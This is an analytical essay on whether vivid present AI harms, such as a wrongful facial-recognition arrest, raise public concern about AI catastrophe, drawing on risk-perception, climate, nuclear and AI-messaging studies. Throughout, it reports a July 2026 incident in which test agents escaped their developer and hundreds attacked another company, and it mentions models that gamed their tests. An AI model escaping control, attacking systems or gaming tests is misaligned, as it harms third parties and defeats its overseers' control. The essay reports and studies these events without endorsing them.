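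Later research distinguished between kinds of bad mood. Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner (2001) found that fearful people were more pessimistic about risks, while angry people were more optimistic. This could matter a good deal for AI, because Lipps's story may mostly make readers angry at the detective, while agents that disguise their commands are more likely to frighten them. But Lu, Efendic and Feldman had mixed results when they repeated the experiments with 780 Americans in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*. They found the predicted pattern for optimism about risk in general and about good or ambiguous events, but not about bad events, which are the ones that matter here.

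### One victim with a name

Campaigners often look for a person like Lipps because they expect a named victim to move people more than a number would. *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007) is one of the main sources for this belief. In one of its experiments, people who had earned $5 by filling in a survey could give some of it to a children's charity. Those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, compared with $1.14 from those who read statistics about hunger in Africa.

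When the researchers told people about this inconsistency, people gave less to the named child but no more to the statistical victims, so total giving fell.

Other researchers have since failed to reproduce the basic effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists one replication, by Maier and colleagues (2024), which estimated the effect at zero. In a related experiment, Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov had found that identifying a victim increased giving only if there was a single victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated that experiment with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. Their participants were no more willing to contribute for a single identified victim than for a single unidentified one, according to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*.

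These experiments were about donations, so a name may still help a story get into a newspaper or stay in a reader's memory. But even if the original result had held up, it would give the grounding claim little support. People who felt sorry for Rokia gave money to help Rokia. The victims of a future AI catastrophe are statistical, since nobody can say who they would be, and sympathy for a woman in a North Dakota case does not obviously extend to them.

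### Distance in time and likelihood

People also picture future risk differently from present harm. According to *construal level theory*, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about events at a greater *psychological distance*. An event can be distant because it is far off in time or space, would happen to people unlike oneself, or may never happen. In a 2002 experiment by Liberman, Trope and Michael Sagristano, students imagined an event such as a camping trip taking place either soon or months later, then sorted a list of related objects into groups. Students who imagined the later event made fewer and broader groups.

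For most people, extinction through AI seems far off and unlikely, so the theory predicts that they will think of it abstractly. This could matter because associations and feelings influence how people see a risk at least as much as analysis does, according to Weber (2006), who was writing about global warming. An abstract risk evokes little feeling. A real incident, with a date and a company's name, might make the future danger easier to picture. But people might just as easily see the incident as separate from the distant danger, especially if nothing in the account connects the two.

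The theory's claim about likelihood is in doubt. Sofia Calderon and colleagues (2020) repeated two experiments in which people had thought more abstractly about unlikely events, and neither replication found the effect. The original experiments had 20 and 34 participants, and the replications had 115 and 120. Much of the public argument about extinction is over whether it could happen at all. If likelihood doesn't affect people's thinking the way distance in time does, showing them that advanced AI may arrive soon won't necessarily persuade those who think a takeover is impossible.

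### What an accident seems to signal

Journalists, experts, companies and campaigners tell people what an event means. The *social amplification of risk* is a framework that Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and others proposed in 1988 to describe how these groups make a risk seem larger or smaller as they pass on news of it. The effects can reach well beyond the victims, for example when customers avoid a whole industry or legislators regulate it.

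Slovic (1987) argued that the alarm an accident causes depends on what it seems to signal about the future. A train crash can kill many people without much wider disturbance, because people think they understand trains. A small accident at a nuclear reactor or genetics laboratory can cause enormous disturbance if people take it as a sign that something worse is coming.

Slovic linked this *signal value* to two qualities found in surveys of how people rate hazards. One is dread, which is strongest for hazards that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic. The other is how unknown a hazard is, which depends on whether it is new, hard to observe or slow to show its effects. Accidents involving hazards that rate highly on both have the greatest signal value. A takeover by AI agents would surely rate highly on both. Police errors are familiar, and Lipps's story has an obvious person to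 blame, so many readers will probably react to it as they would to a train crash. The July intrusion is closer to Slovic's reactor accident because it surprised even researchers who study such agents.

Signal value supports the grounding claim more than any other mechanism in this literature, because it is already about the future. It is also harder to test than the others, because a framework that allows for both amplification and damping can fit almost any public reaction after the fact. Pachur cites conflicting results even on the narrower question of whether news coverage changes how risky people think something is. One comparison found that Americans and Hungarians perceived risks differently in ways that matched their countries' news, but a study that followed people over time found no link between changes in coverage and changes in perceived risk.

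### When the example stays an example

Even if Lipps's case makes false arrests easier to think of, despite Pachur's results, availability predicts only that readers will think false arrests are more common. It gives no reason to expect that they will think AI agents are more likely to escape from a laboratory. Tversky and Kahneman mention the common experience of seeing an overturned car by the road and temporarily thinking an accident more likely. We wouldn't expect that sight to make the driver more afraid of an unrelated danger, such as a shipwreck.

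Tversky and Kahneman suggested how people might judge the likelihood of an event that has never happened. With no past examples to recall, people try to imagine how the present could lead to the outcome. The outcome seems likely if a plausible story comes easily, and impossible if none comes. They thought, for instance, that watching a film in which a malfunction starts a nuclear war would make such a war seem more likely. This part of their article is openly speculative and isn't based on an experiment, but it describes the problem of judging the risk of extinction through AI rather well.

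A present harm may raise concern about a different future risk by supplying a step that was missing from the story. Before July 2026, many people could not imagine how a program could get out of the company that made it. Now that some programs have, people can more easily imagine what could happen next. Lipps's case supplies no such step, however much it upsets people. But the step does not have to be true. A good film might raise concern as much as a real intrusion, which should worry anyone who wants public concern to follow the evidence.

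Past harms could also limit what people prepare for. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who wrote in 1962 that people on flood plains were "very much prisoners of their experience". The floods they had recently lived through seemed to set the largest loss they thought they should worry about. A public whose worst examples of AI harm are months in jail and stolen passwords might ask for protection only against similar harms. If people have a finite pool of worry, they might even worry less about anything larger.

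### Near misses

A near-disaster can leave people less worried than before. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley showed this in a series of experiments, starting with *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, people evaluated the manager of an unmanned space mission that succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. The manager made the same decisions in every version. People gave similar ratings when the mission succeeded and when it escaped failure by luck.

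In another experiment, participants had to decide whether a Mars rover should drive through a dust storm or wait. Everyone received the same probability that the storm would cripple the rover. Some also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms undamaged, and these people were more willing to drive. Since they already knew the probability, the earlier luck should have made no difference. Apparently the same probability felt less risky to people who knew the rover had escaped damage before.

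Tinsley and Dillon then worked with Matthew Cronin to look for the conditions under which a near miss has the opposite effect. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012) distinguishes between disasters that did not happen and those that almost happened. In some of the experiments, participants imagined that a hurricane was approaching their home. If they had come through earlier storms without damage, they tended to conclude that their home had withstood the storms, and were less inclined to take precautions. If the account included a sign of how close the damage had come, such as a tree that fell on a neighbour's car, they were more likely to conclude that their home had narrowly escaped damage, and the false reassurance went away. The researchers found the same pattern in decisions about cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling.

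Most of these decisions were hypothetical, and most of the evidence comes from one team. But the effect appeared in people both with and without real experience of the hazards, which makes it harder to attribute to inexperience.

The July intrusion can be described accurately in a way that reassures people or in a way that alarms them. A person who hears only that nobody was hurt and that OpenAI locked away the prototype might reasonably feel that the safeguards worked, and end up less concerned than someone who never heard of the intrusion. A more alarming account would emphasize that hundreds of agents attacked another company and that OpenAI found out only after they had stopped. OpenAI encouraged the more alarming interpretation when it called the intrusion a "warning shot".

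Professionals may be just as prone as other people to judge something safer because it hasn't yet caused serious harm. When OpenAI's staff let the test continue after the June alarm, the agents' earlier escapes had had no serious consequences. That may have made the agents' behaviour look safer than it was, although the staff may have reasoned differently.

### When concern should spread

Taken together, the experiments give little reason to expect that just any AI harm will make people fear future AI. They do suggest which cases are more likely to have that effect, and the suggestions are definite enough to turn out wrong:

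1. An account of the July intrusion should raise concern about losing control of AI by more than an account of Lipps's arrest does, even among readers whom the arrest upsets more. The intrusion supplies steps in a story about loss of control, and the arrest doesn't.
2. If concern really transfers, a story about an AI harm should raise concern about future AI by more than it raises concern about floods or cancer. If all of them rise equally, the story has only put people in a bad mood.
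3. The same near miss should raise concern when the account stresses how close the damage came. It should do little, or even lower concern, when the account stresses that the safeguards held.
4. A harm should have more effect on people's view of future AI when the developers themselves seem not to understand what happened. A careless official in the story should weaken the effect, because readers can blame him and leave AI out of it.
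5. People who could not previously imagine how an AI system might get out of control should change their minds most. Experts who already knew of many models that had gamed their tests should hardly change theirs.
6. A harm to a friend or relative should have more effect than a similar harm in the news, at least on how common people think such harms are.
7. Concern that rests on a passing mood should fade within days. Concern that rests on a new understanding of how things could go wrong should last longer.
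8. Given the failed replications, naming the victim should make little difference. If an otherwise identical message about AI works much better with a name in it, the replications are a poor guide to this subject.

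## What climate change and nuclear power show about public concern

If one vivid harm reliably made people fear a bigger one to come, opinion polls should show a clear rise in concern after decades of floods, heatwaves and reactor accidents. Unlike most of the psychology experiments, studies of climate change and nuclear power can use real disasters and surveys from before and after them. The surveys can also show how long any new concern lasted.

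### Floods and heatwaves

In early 2010, interviewers asked 1,822 people in Great Britain whether they had recently experienced flooding in their local area, and 363 said they had. Spence, Poortinga and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptions of climate change and willingness to save energy*, found that these people were only slightly more worried about climate change than the others. They averaged 3.03 on a four-point scale, against 2.90 for the others, a gap of about 0.14 standard deviations. The gap was larger (0.33) when people were asked whether climate change would affect their own area, and smaller (0.08) when they were asked whether they would greatly reduce their energy use. The gap shrank as the questions moved from the local harm to the global danger and what to do about it.

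The flood may not have caused the difference. The survey took place only once, and people who already worry about the climate may be more likely to notice and remember a flooded street. Spence and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume which came first. Data from two British communities in 2003 had shown hardly any difference between flood victims and other residents. The victims tended to see flooding as separate from climate change and blamed local causes such as badly maintained watercourses, much as a reader of Angela Lipps's story might blame the detective. Spence and colleagues suggest that by 2010, after more big floods and years of climate news, people had begun to connect the two.

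Howe, Marlon and colleagues (2019) reviewed 73 papers in *How will climate change shape climate opinion?* and found that the link between people's experience of weather and their views on climate change depended heavily on how researchers measured experience. Of the 32 papers that asked people what weather they had lived through, 27 found a link. Papers that used weather records had mixed results, and the few that followed opinion over time generally found little or no effect. One reason for the discrepancy is that opinions also affect memory, so people who already worry about global warming are more likely to say they have experienced it.

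The same doubt applies to a much larger study by Fabian Dablander of the University of Amsterdam, which covered more than 128,000 people in 142 countries. According to AlphaGalileo's *Extreme weather shapes climate change perceptions worldwide*, people who reported experiencing a climate-related hazard in the past five years were more likely to call climate change a very serious threat. The pattern is unlikely to be a local accident given the number of countries, but the large sample doesn't help establish whether the reported experience or the concern came first.

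Unusual weather probably has some effect on public concern about climate change. The largest American analysis in the review by Howe and colleagues, with about 348,500 survey responses from 1999 to 2017, found a small but consistent rise in worry in states that had warmer years. Howe and colleagues add that if unusual weather influenced opinion as much as party loyalty does in the United States, researchers would almost certainly have noticed by now.

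Two newer studies use better methods. Sansone (2026), in *Come Rain or Shine*, matched a long-running British survey with daily temperatures in each respondent's neighbourhood. Because interviews take place all year, some people happened to answer just after extreme heat and others did not. The heat raised concern about the climate by about 3%, mostly among people who were initially less concerned. The effect disappeared within two or three months.

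Over several years the effect went the other way. Concern rose overall between the survey rounds of 2012–14 and 2018–20, but it rose about 2 points less on a 100-point scale among people who had lived through the most hot spells. Sansone attributes this to people with a lot at stake playing down the danger to avoid anxiety, though the evidence is only suggestive. Most of the hot spells lasted little more than a day, so they are a poor guide to the effect of a real disaster. Still, people may get used to a steady series of small AI incidents instead of growing more alarmed.

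Quoß and Rudolph (2026), in *How to Prove Anything with the Weather*, studied almost 3,000 Swiss residents who answered the same questions before and after the record summers of 2018 and 2019. Extreme weather can reasonably be defined in hundreds of ways, so they ran the same analysis with 34 definitions. Extreme weather appeared to raise support for stricter climate policy under two definitions and to lower it under one, and the other 31 showed no significant effect. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results in 34 attempts. People exposed to more extreme heat, according to weather records, didn't perceive the weather as more extreme than other people did. Since almost all published studies report that extreme weather raises concern, Quoß and Rudolph suspect that many null results were never published.

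Disasters may change attitudes toward climate change more than hot days do, but not for long. *The effect of different extreme weather events on attitudes toward climate change* (Visconti and Young, 2024) used an American survey that questioned the same people three times, and found a small effect for fires and none for storms, floods or hurricanes. The effect of fires was short-lived, according to Inside Climate News' *Many People Aren't Connecting the Dots Between Climate Change and Extreme Weather*. *Study shows disaster can sway votes but won't deliver climate action* (Darnell, 2026) reports that researchers compared Australian postcodes from 2013 to 2022 and found that disasters changed beliefs and votes only for a short time afterwards.

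Most of these studies compare people hit by extreme weather with people who were not, but both groups watch the same news. If a disaster alarms a whole country equally, the comparison will show no effect, and this limitation matters for AI. The share of Australians who were "very concerned" about climate change rose from 24% in 2018 to 42% in 2022. In UNSW's *Most people already think climate change is 'here and now'* (2023), the psychologist Ben Newell thinks this is almost certainly linked to the bushfires of 2019–20, whose smoke and pictures reached far more people than the flames did. He may well be right, but there were also mass school strikes over the climate in those years, and a national trend cannot separate the effect of the fires from that of the strikes.

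### Blaming the climate for the weather

A flood can make someone more worried about climate change only if they think the two are connected. Cologna, Meiler and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world*, tested this with 71,922 people in 68 countries. They asked people how much they thought climate change had worsened extreme weather in their country, and how strongly they supported five policies, from protecting forests to taxing fossil fuels. They also estimated how much of each country's population had lived through seven kinds of extreme weather in recent decades.

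People who blamed the weather more on climate change supported the policies more. Exposure made no clear difference to support for five of the seven kinds of weather. Support was higher in countries with more wildfires and lower in countries with more heavy rain, but both patterns disappeared when the researchers accounted for each country's land area and general level of belief in climate change.

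This fits the idea that concern transfers only when people see a common cause, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Cologna and colleagues knew how exposed each country was, but not whether any particular person had been in a flood. They also point out that people who already support climate policy may be quicker to attribute a storm to climate change.

*Subjective attribution, experiences, behaviors, and climate policy* (2026) gives a better idea of the order of events because it followed people through several American hurricanes and a severe rainstorm in California. Going through a storm did not, on average, make people more likely to blame climate change. Those who did blame it also did more about it, and for some kinds of action the link was stronger among people who had a bad experience in the storm. It seems that a disaster can make people act more on an explanation they already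 have, but that they have to get the explanation from somewhere else.

Even when concern rises, voters may not give the issue higher priority. *Experiencing climate change* (Gärtner and Schoen, 2021) combined repeated surveys of up to 18,010 German voters between 2016 and 2019 with records from 514 weather stations. Unusual local weather did not make people more aware of climate change as a political problem.

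### Making climate change seem closer

Campaigners have also tried to reduce psychological distance directly, by describing climate change as a local problem. *"Proximising" climate change reconsidered* (Brügger, Morton and Dessai, 2016) tested this approach on 80 British psychology students, who each read one of two texts about the causes and consequences of climate change. One text referred to the UK in three places where the other referred to the whole world. Average support for policies to cut emissions was 3.58 out of 5 after the British version and 3.54 after the global one, and the students' own intentions to cut emissions were the same in both groups.

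Three mentions of the UK is a very mild treatment, and a check found no sign that the British version made students think more concretely. Schuldt, Rickard and Yang (2018), in *Does reduced psychological distance increase climate engagement?*, had more success in changing how close the problem seemed. They used a visual task to make the Maldives, an island nation threatened by rising seas, look nearer to or further from the United States. Americans who saw the nearer version judged the islands closer and described the islands' troubles in more concrete words, but they were no more willing to support climate policy.

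Brügger and colleagues did find that the texts changed which feelings and beliefs were linked to people's judgements of risk. Among students who read about the UK, the more frightened ones saw more risk. Among those who read about the world, fear was not linked to perceived risk, but the more sceptical ones saw less of it. In a later experiment, the researchers tried to raise or lower fear with videos and could not reproduce the pattern, so fear may not have been the cause. If the pattern is real, a message about nearby harm might influence frightened people without changing the average response.

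These messages most likely had weak results because the belief they try to correct, that climate change is distant, is not very common. In *The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated*, van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute (2023) reviewed 27 opinion polls and found that most people already thought climate change was happening now and nearby. Even in 1997, almost half of Americans thought it had begun. The researchers also reviewed 30 studies that tried to change how distant climate change seemed, and found very little evidence that this led to more climate action.

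### Three reactor accidents

Most people learn about a reactor accident from the news, as they would if an AI agent broke into a company. In that respect, nuclear power resembles AI more than the weather does.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 released little radiation and killed nobody. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who opposed having a nuclear plant within five miles of their home rose from about 45% in 1976 to 60% just after the accident. The sociologist Allan Mazur compared polls with news coverage and found that opposition jumped while the accident filled the news, then partly fell back within a couple of months. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap's history of American polling on nuclear power (1994) shows opposition then rising again, more slowly, and by the early 1980s most Americans opposed building more plants. Reactors were also running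 far over budget at the time, so the accident wasn't the only reason to turn against them.

The explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 sent fallout across Europe. Opposition to nuclear power rose in most European countries, by widely varying amounts, and then eased in many of them over the following months. Italian voters rejected nuclear power in referendums in November 1987, while the accident was still fresh in memory, and the country closed its remaining reactors.

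After the meltdowns at Fukushima in March 2011, the polling network WIN-Gallup International asked people in 47 countries for their current view of nuclear power and the view they had held before the accident. Support fell from 57% to 49% overall, and from 62% to 39% in Japan. The pre-accident figures rely on people remembering their old opinions correctly, which they often don't. Polls that asked the same question before and after the accident found that opinion changed more unevenly. Gallup found that 57% of Americans favoured nuclear energy both a few days before the accident and a year later. Wouter Poortinga and colleagues (2013) found that British attitudes had hardly changed, while the Japanese had lost much of their trust in nuclear power and in the people who regulated it. Supporters of restarting Japan's reactors did not outnumber opponents in the *Asahi* newspaper's polls until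 2023.

So a serious accident could move opinion by ten points or more, and the change lasted longest where people had lived with the consequences. But the fear was of another reactor accident, in which the same kind of machine would fail in the same kind of way. That is about the easiest fear for an accident to raise. To learn whether a small harm makes people fear a very different and much larger one, researchers would need to know whether Three Mile Island made Americans more afraid of nuclear war, which these polls did not measure.

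Influence may also run in the opposite direction, from fear of a larger danger to concern about a smaller one. The historian Spencer Weart argued in *Nuclear Fear* (1988) that people's images of reactors drew on their older fear of the bomb. If so, part of the alarm at Three Mile Island came from that fear. Fear of a machine takeover might likewise make people take a minor AI incident more seriously. A pollster who saw both fears rise together could easily mistake this effect for evidence for the grounding claim.

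### A film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors in a nearby town slowly die of radiation sickness. About 100 million people watched it. The broadcast was close to a test of Tversky and Kahneman's guess that a film could make nuclear war seem more likely. People still often say the film changed how Americans thought about nuclear weapons.

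Researchers who had planned surveys in advance found much smaller effects. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans just before and after the broadcast, and their answers about defence policy and the likelihood of nuclear war barely changed. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman (1985), who interviewed the same people before and after, found only limited effects on political attitudes.

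One explanation is that viewers learned little from the film. A year earlier, about a million people had marched in New York against nuclear weapons, and Americans had grown up with the idea that nuclear war would be horrible. The film made that idea more vivid but didn't fill a gap in their understanding. It is therefore a poor test of what happens when an event shows people something they had not thought possible.

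A public poll can also miss a film's effect on the few viewers with the power to change policy. President Reagan saw *The Day After* before its broadcast and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Four years later he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. He already disliked nuclear weapons, and a new Soviet leader had made a deal possible, so nobody can say how much the film contributed.

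### Why the ozone hole caught on

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar (1998) asked why, in the late 1980s, the ozone hole became an urgent public issue while it was hard to keep people interested in global warming, which threatened to do more damage.

Ungar's answer was mostly that people could easily picture the ozone problem. They could imagine the ozone layer as a shield with a hole that let dangerous rays through. Shields and rays were familiar from films and video games, so people needed little science to understand the threat. The rays could also cause skin cancer, so anyone who sunbathed could feel personally at risk. The greenhouse effect had no comparable image, and a slightly warmer world sounded pleasant to people in cold countries. Global warming did attract public interest in the hot, dry American summer of 1988, when the climate scientist James Hansen told the Senate that warming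 had begun. But Ungar (1992) described how interest declined again once the weather no longer fit the story.

The comparison is awkward for the grounding claim because the ozone hole had almost no victims. It opened over Antarctica, where hardly anyone lives, and the extra cancers were mostly a forecast. A measurement of existing ozone loss and a clear account of how it led to harm were enough to concern people before much harm had occurred.

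Public alarm was also only part of the reason governments acted. A small number of companies made the ozone-depleting chemicals, and substitutes were within reach. The Montreal Protocol, signed in 1987, required far less of countries than an agreement to give up coal and oil would have. Ungar's account better explains why people paid attention than why the treaty worked.

### Disasters that change policy

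The political scientist Sam Rowan, interviewed by the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, finds that temperature shocks and natural disasters do not seem to lead to climate policy reforms at any level of government. Some other disasters, however, have changed the law within months.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied this difference in *After Disaster* (1997). Birkland defines a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at about the same time. A near miss can count, because it can reveal the possibility of greater harm. The definition avoids a circular argument by leaving out the event's results, and some focusing events change nothing.

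Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes suggests that a disaster gives organised experts an audience, but that they need to have their proposals ready. American seismologists and engineers had long worked together on making buildings safer, and after an earthquake they could tell Congress what to do next. No equally organised group worked on hurricanes, so after a hurricane Congress mostly talked about relief money.

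Oil spills fit the same pattern. Congress had argued for about fourteen years over who should pay for spills when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. Supporters of legislation already had most of a bill, and pictures of dying sea otters made it hard to keep blocking it. The Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

The reaction to Fukushima is perhaps the clearest example. Germany is about 9,000 kilometres from the damaged reactors, but it had a large anti-nuclear movement, a Green party with seats in parliament, and an earlier law for closing its nuclear plants, which Angela Merkel's government had only recently weakened. Within months of the accident the government reversed itself, and the last German reactors closed in 2023. Britain, where public opinion hardly changed, kept its plans for new reactors. It had no comparable movement with an old plan to return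 to.

None of this requires a lasting rise in public concern. The opening may last only weeks, about as long as concern over a heatwave seems to last, but that can be enough if somebody has a proposal ready. The weakness of Birkland's account is that it is easier to see afterwards which groups were ready than to predict which ones will be.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Climate campaigners can link present harms to future ones more easily than people who warn about AI can. Most scientists accept that the greenhouse gases that worsen today's heatwaves will also worsen future ones. A person who blames climate change for a flood has already linked the flood to the larger danger. With AI, a person has to decide that AI was at fault and then, separately, that the same fault could lead to a catastrophe.

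This affects what a campaigner can honestly say. A climate scientist who explains how warming makes heatwaves worse is filling a gap in people's knowledge, whereas a campaigner who presents a false facial recognition match as a sign of a coming machine takeover is creating a belief that the evidence barely supports. That might well raise concern, but the concern would be fragile, because any critic could point out how little a mistaken match has in common with a takeover.

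The finding that people don't connect storms to climate change without an explanation probably applies to AI too. News of an AI incident is unlikely to make people think about future systems unless somebody they trust explains the connection. OpenAI's talk of a "warning shot" may not persuade people who suspect the company of advertising its models.

The size of the effect is harder to carry over to AI. The Swiss and British heat studies don't show that an AI incident will have no effect, because an intrusion isn't confined to one area and reaches nearly everyone through the news. Judging by the nuclear polls, which are a better guide, a frightening AI incident with weeks of coverage might move opinion about AI by around ten points, and some of that shift would fade within a few months. Concern about extinction would presumably move less, since extinction resembles the incident less than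 a second meltdown resembles the first.

On the other hand, people may have more left to learn about AI. Most already thought that climate change had started, and nearly everyone in 1983 knew that nuclear war would be terrible, so they had little to learn from messages about either. An AI incident that supplies a missing step, as the July intrusion did, could have more effect than another flood or another film about nuclear war, at least the first time.

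Birkland's work suggests that people who want new rules for AI should focus less on keeping the public alarmed and more on having a specific proposal ready before the next incident. An obvious candidate is lowering the threshold in the California and New York laws on reporting AI incidents, which did not cover the July intrusion. This change would be easy to draft in advance and to explain in the week after a break-in, and legislators could vote for it whatever they think about the risk of human extinction from AI.

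## Experiments that show people different AI risks

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have tested directly how people react to news about AI by showing them different messages about its dangers. Surveys about floods and reactor accidents give only indirect evidence of this.

To test transfer well, researchers would randomly assign people to read about either a present AI harm, such as a wrongful arrest, or something unrelated. They would then ask both groups how worried they were about losing control of future AI. To rule out a passing bad mood as the cause, they would also ask about floods and repeat all the questions a few weeks later. None of the experiments below does all of this.

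### Headlines about catastrophe and about present harms

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Hoes and Gilardi ran three survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They recruited everyone through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three groups each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about harms AI is already doing, and the third about its benefits. A fourth group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in content but not in style.

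In February people rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes. The researchers realised that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how serious it would be, so in May they asked about the two separately. In June they asked all three questions. The table shows by how many points the catastrophe headlines raised or lowered people's ratings. An asterisk marks effects that stayed statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four would pass the usual threshold by luck even if all of them were false.

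| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Impact of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |

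The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point out of five. They did not consistently reduce worry about present harms. The closest thing to a distraction effect was a drop of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not reappear in the larger June sample. People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

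Hoes announced the result on social media by saying that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects to the phrase but points out that any bias it reveals would have worked against the finding. The finding concerns individuals' worries and, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes, doesn't show what happens to funding and regulation.

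The grounding claim depends instead on whether people who read about present harms became more worried about existential risk than people who read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi collected the data needed to test this, but the main text of their article gives no figure for the effect. They plot the group averages in a chart and draw no conclusion about the difference. Their data may be the best that exist on transfer, and they have published them, so anyone with some statistical training could estimate the effect.

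The table shows that in February, the catastrophe headlines also raised ratings of AI's capability to cause present harms, by almost two-thirds as much as they raised ratings for existential harm. In June, the increase for present harms was about half the increase for existential harm, but it was not statistically significant after the correction. Judging by the margins of error on its other results, the June experiment should have been able to detect an effect of about 0.15 points out of five from present-harm headlines on existential ratings.

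Even a clear effect would need careful interpretation, because the question is partly about what AI is capable of, and any headline that makes AI sound powerful might raise the answer. The researchers also asked some participants how important other social problems were, which could help show whether the headlines had just made people gloomier in general. A finding of no effect would mostly be evidence about harms such as bias and misinformation, because the experiments took place two years before the July 2026 intrusion.

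### Stories about particular cases

For an honours thesis, Tabi Ward led a study of whether telling one victim's story makes people more concerned about AI. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, a summary by the research team, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased face recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or AI-designed chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern about AI rose after every story, but significantly more after the versions about a victim.

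This result counts against the expectation that an identified victim would make little difference, which came from failed replications of experiments on charitable giving. The summary doesn't include the size of the difference, so it may be small. Readers rated the victim stories as more vivid, and the team attributes the victims' effect to this vividness, based on its analysis. That seems plausible, but the team did not vary vividness separately from the victim, so something else about the stories could be responsible.

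The study can't show transfer, because it measured concern about AI risks in general. A reader of the face-recognition story may have become more worried about face recognition and nothing else. The most compelling story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was invented and set in the future, while the others came from news reports. So at least in this study, a harm did not have to be real to raise concern, as Tversky and Kahneman had guessed about films.

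The only test here that used the July intrusion is much less rigorous. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August, and reported them in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). Conservative and liberal men and women used dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script about AI risk. Engagious expected to win people's trust by talking about AI problems they already cared about, and then to use that trust to introduce catastrophic risks. This theory was very close to the grounding claim.

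In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, to make catastrophe plausible. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the intrusion at Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the intrusion, although OpenAI had disclosed it more than three weeks earlier. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports that catastrophic risks no longer struck people as fearmongering.

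If the firm is right about the cause, an incident that supplied a missing step in the argument persuaded conservatives of the larger danger, and everyday harms did not. But Engagious changed several things at once. The August script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it said that AI is dehumanising, where the July script had said that AI makes people dumber. It also left out three unpopular billionaires, which may have helped. The firm did not assign people to the scripts at random, and its summary gives neither the number of participants nor their scores. I would treat the result as a good reason to run a proper experiment.

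In the August round, participants drew their own comparisons to *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. So they could already picture a machine escaping human control, but had lacked a reason to think it could happen in real life. In the July round, people supported all six of the proposed rules, such as government testing of AI systems, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

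Personal experience of AI may affect people's views of other AI risks even less than news does. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes research on workers managed by an algorithm. Whether their experience was good or bad, it did not change their views on the use of AI in policing, welfare or education. Expert commentary on AI's possible effects on society did change their opinions, and the change was still present days later. Bad experiences with an algorithmic boss did not raise concern even about unfair welfare algorithms, which are a much more closely related risk than human extinction.

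### Which messages people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about AI risks on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to see which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. It tested three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

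They used *best-worst scaling*, also called MaxDiff. Each person saw fifteen sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. On average, a person saw each message about three times. In a simple version of the scoring, a message gets +1 each time someone picks it as most compelling, −1 each time someone picks it as least compelling, and 0 otherwise.

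Suppose two voters, Ann and Bob, see the same four messages. The numbers show, out of ten, how ready each message makes them to sign a petition.

| Message about | Ann | Bob | Score from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 9 | 3 | +1 |
| Jobs | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Weapons | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Extinction | 6 | 0 | −1 |

Ann would probably sign after reading any of the messages and Bob would sign after none, yet their scores are identical because they made the same choices. Best-worst scaling orders messages well because people can't call everything "very important". But the scores are only relative, so some message has to come last even if all of them work.

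The method also can't detect transfer. If the message about children doubled Ann's fear of extinction, her answers wouldn't show it, because nobody asks her about that fear before or after the message.

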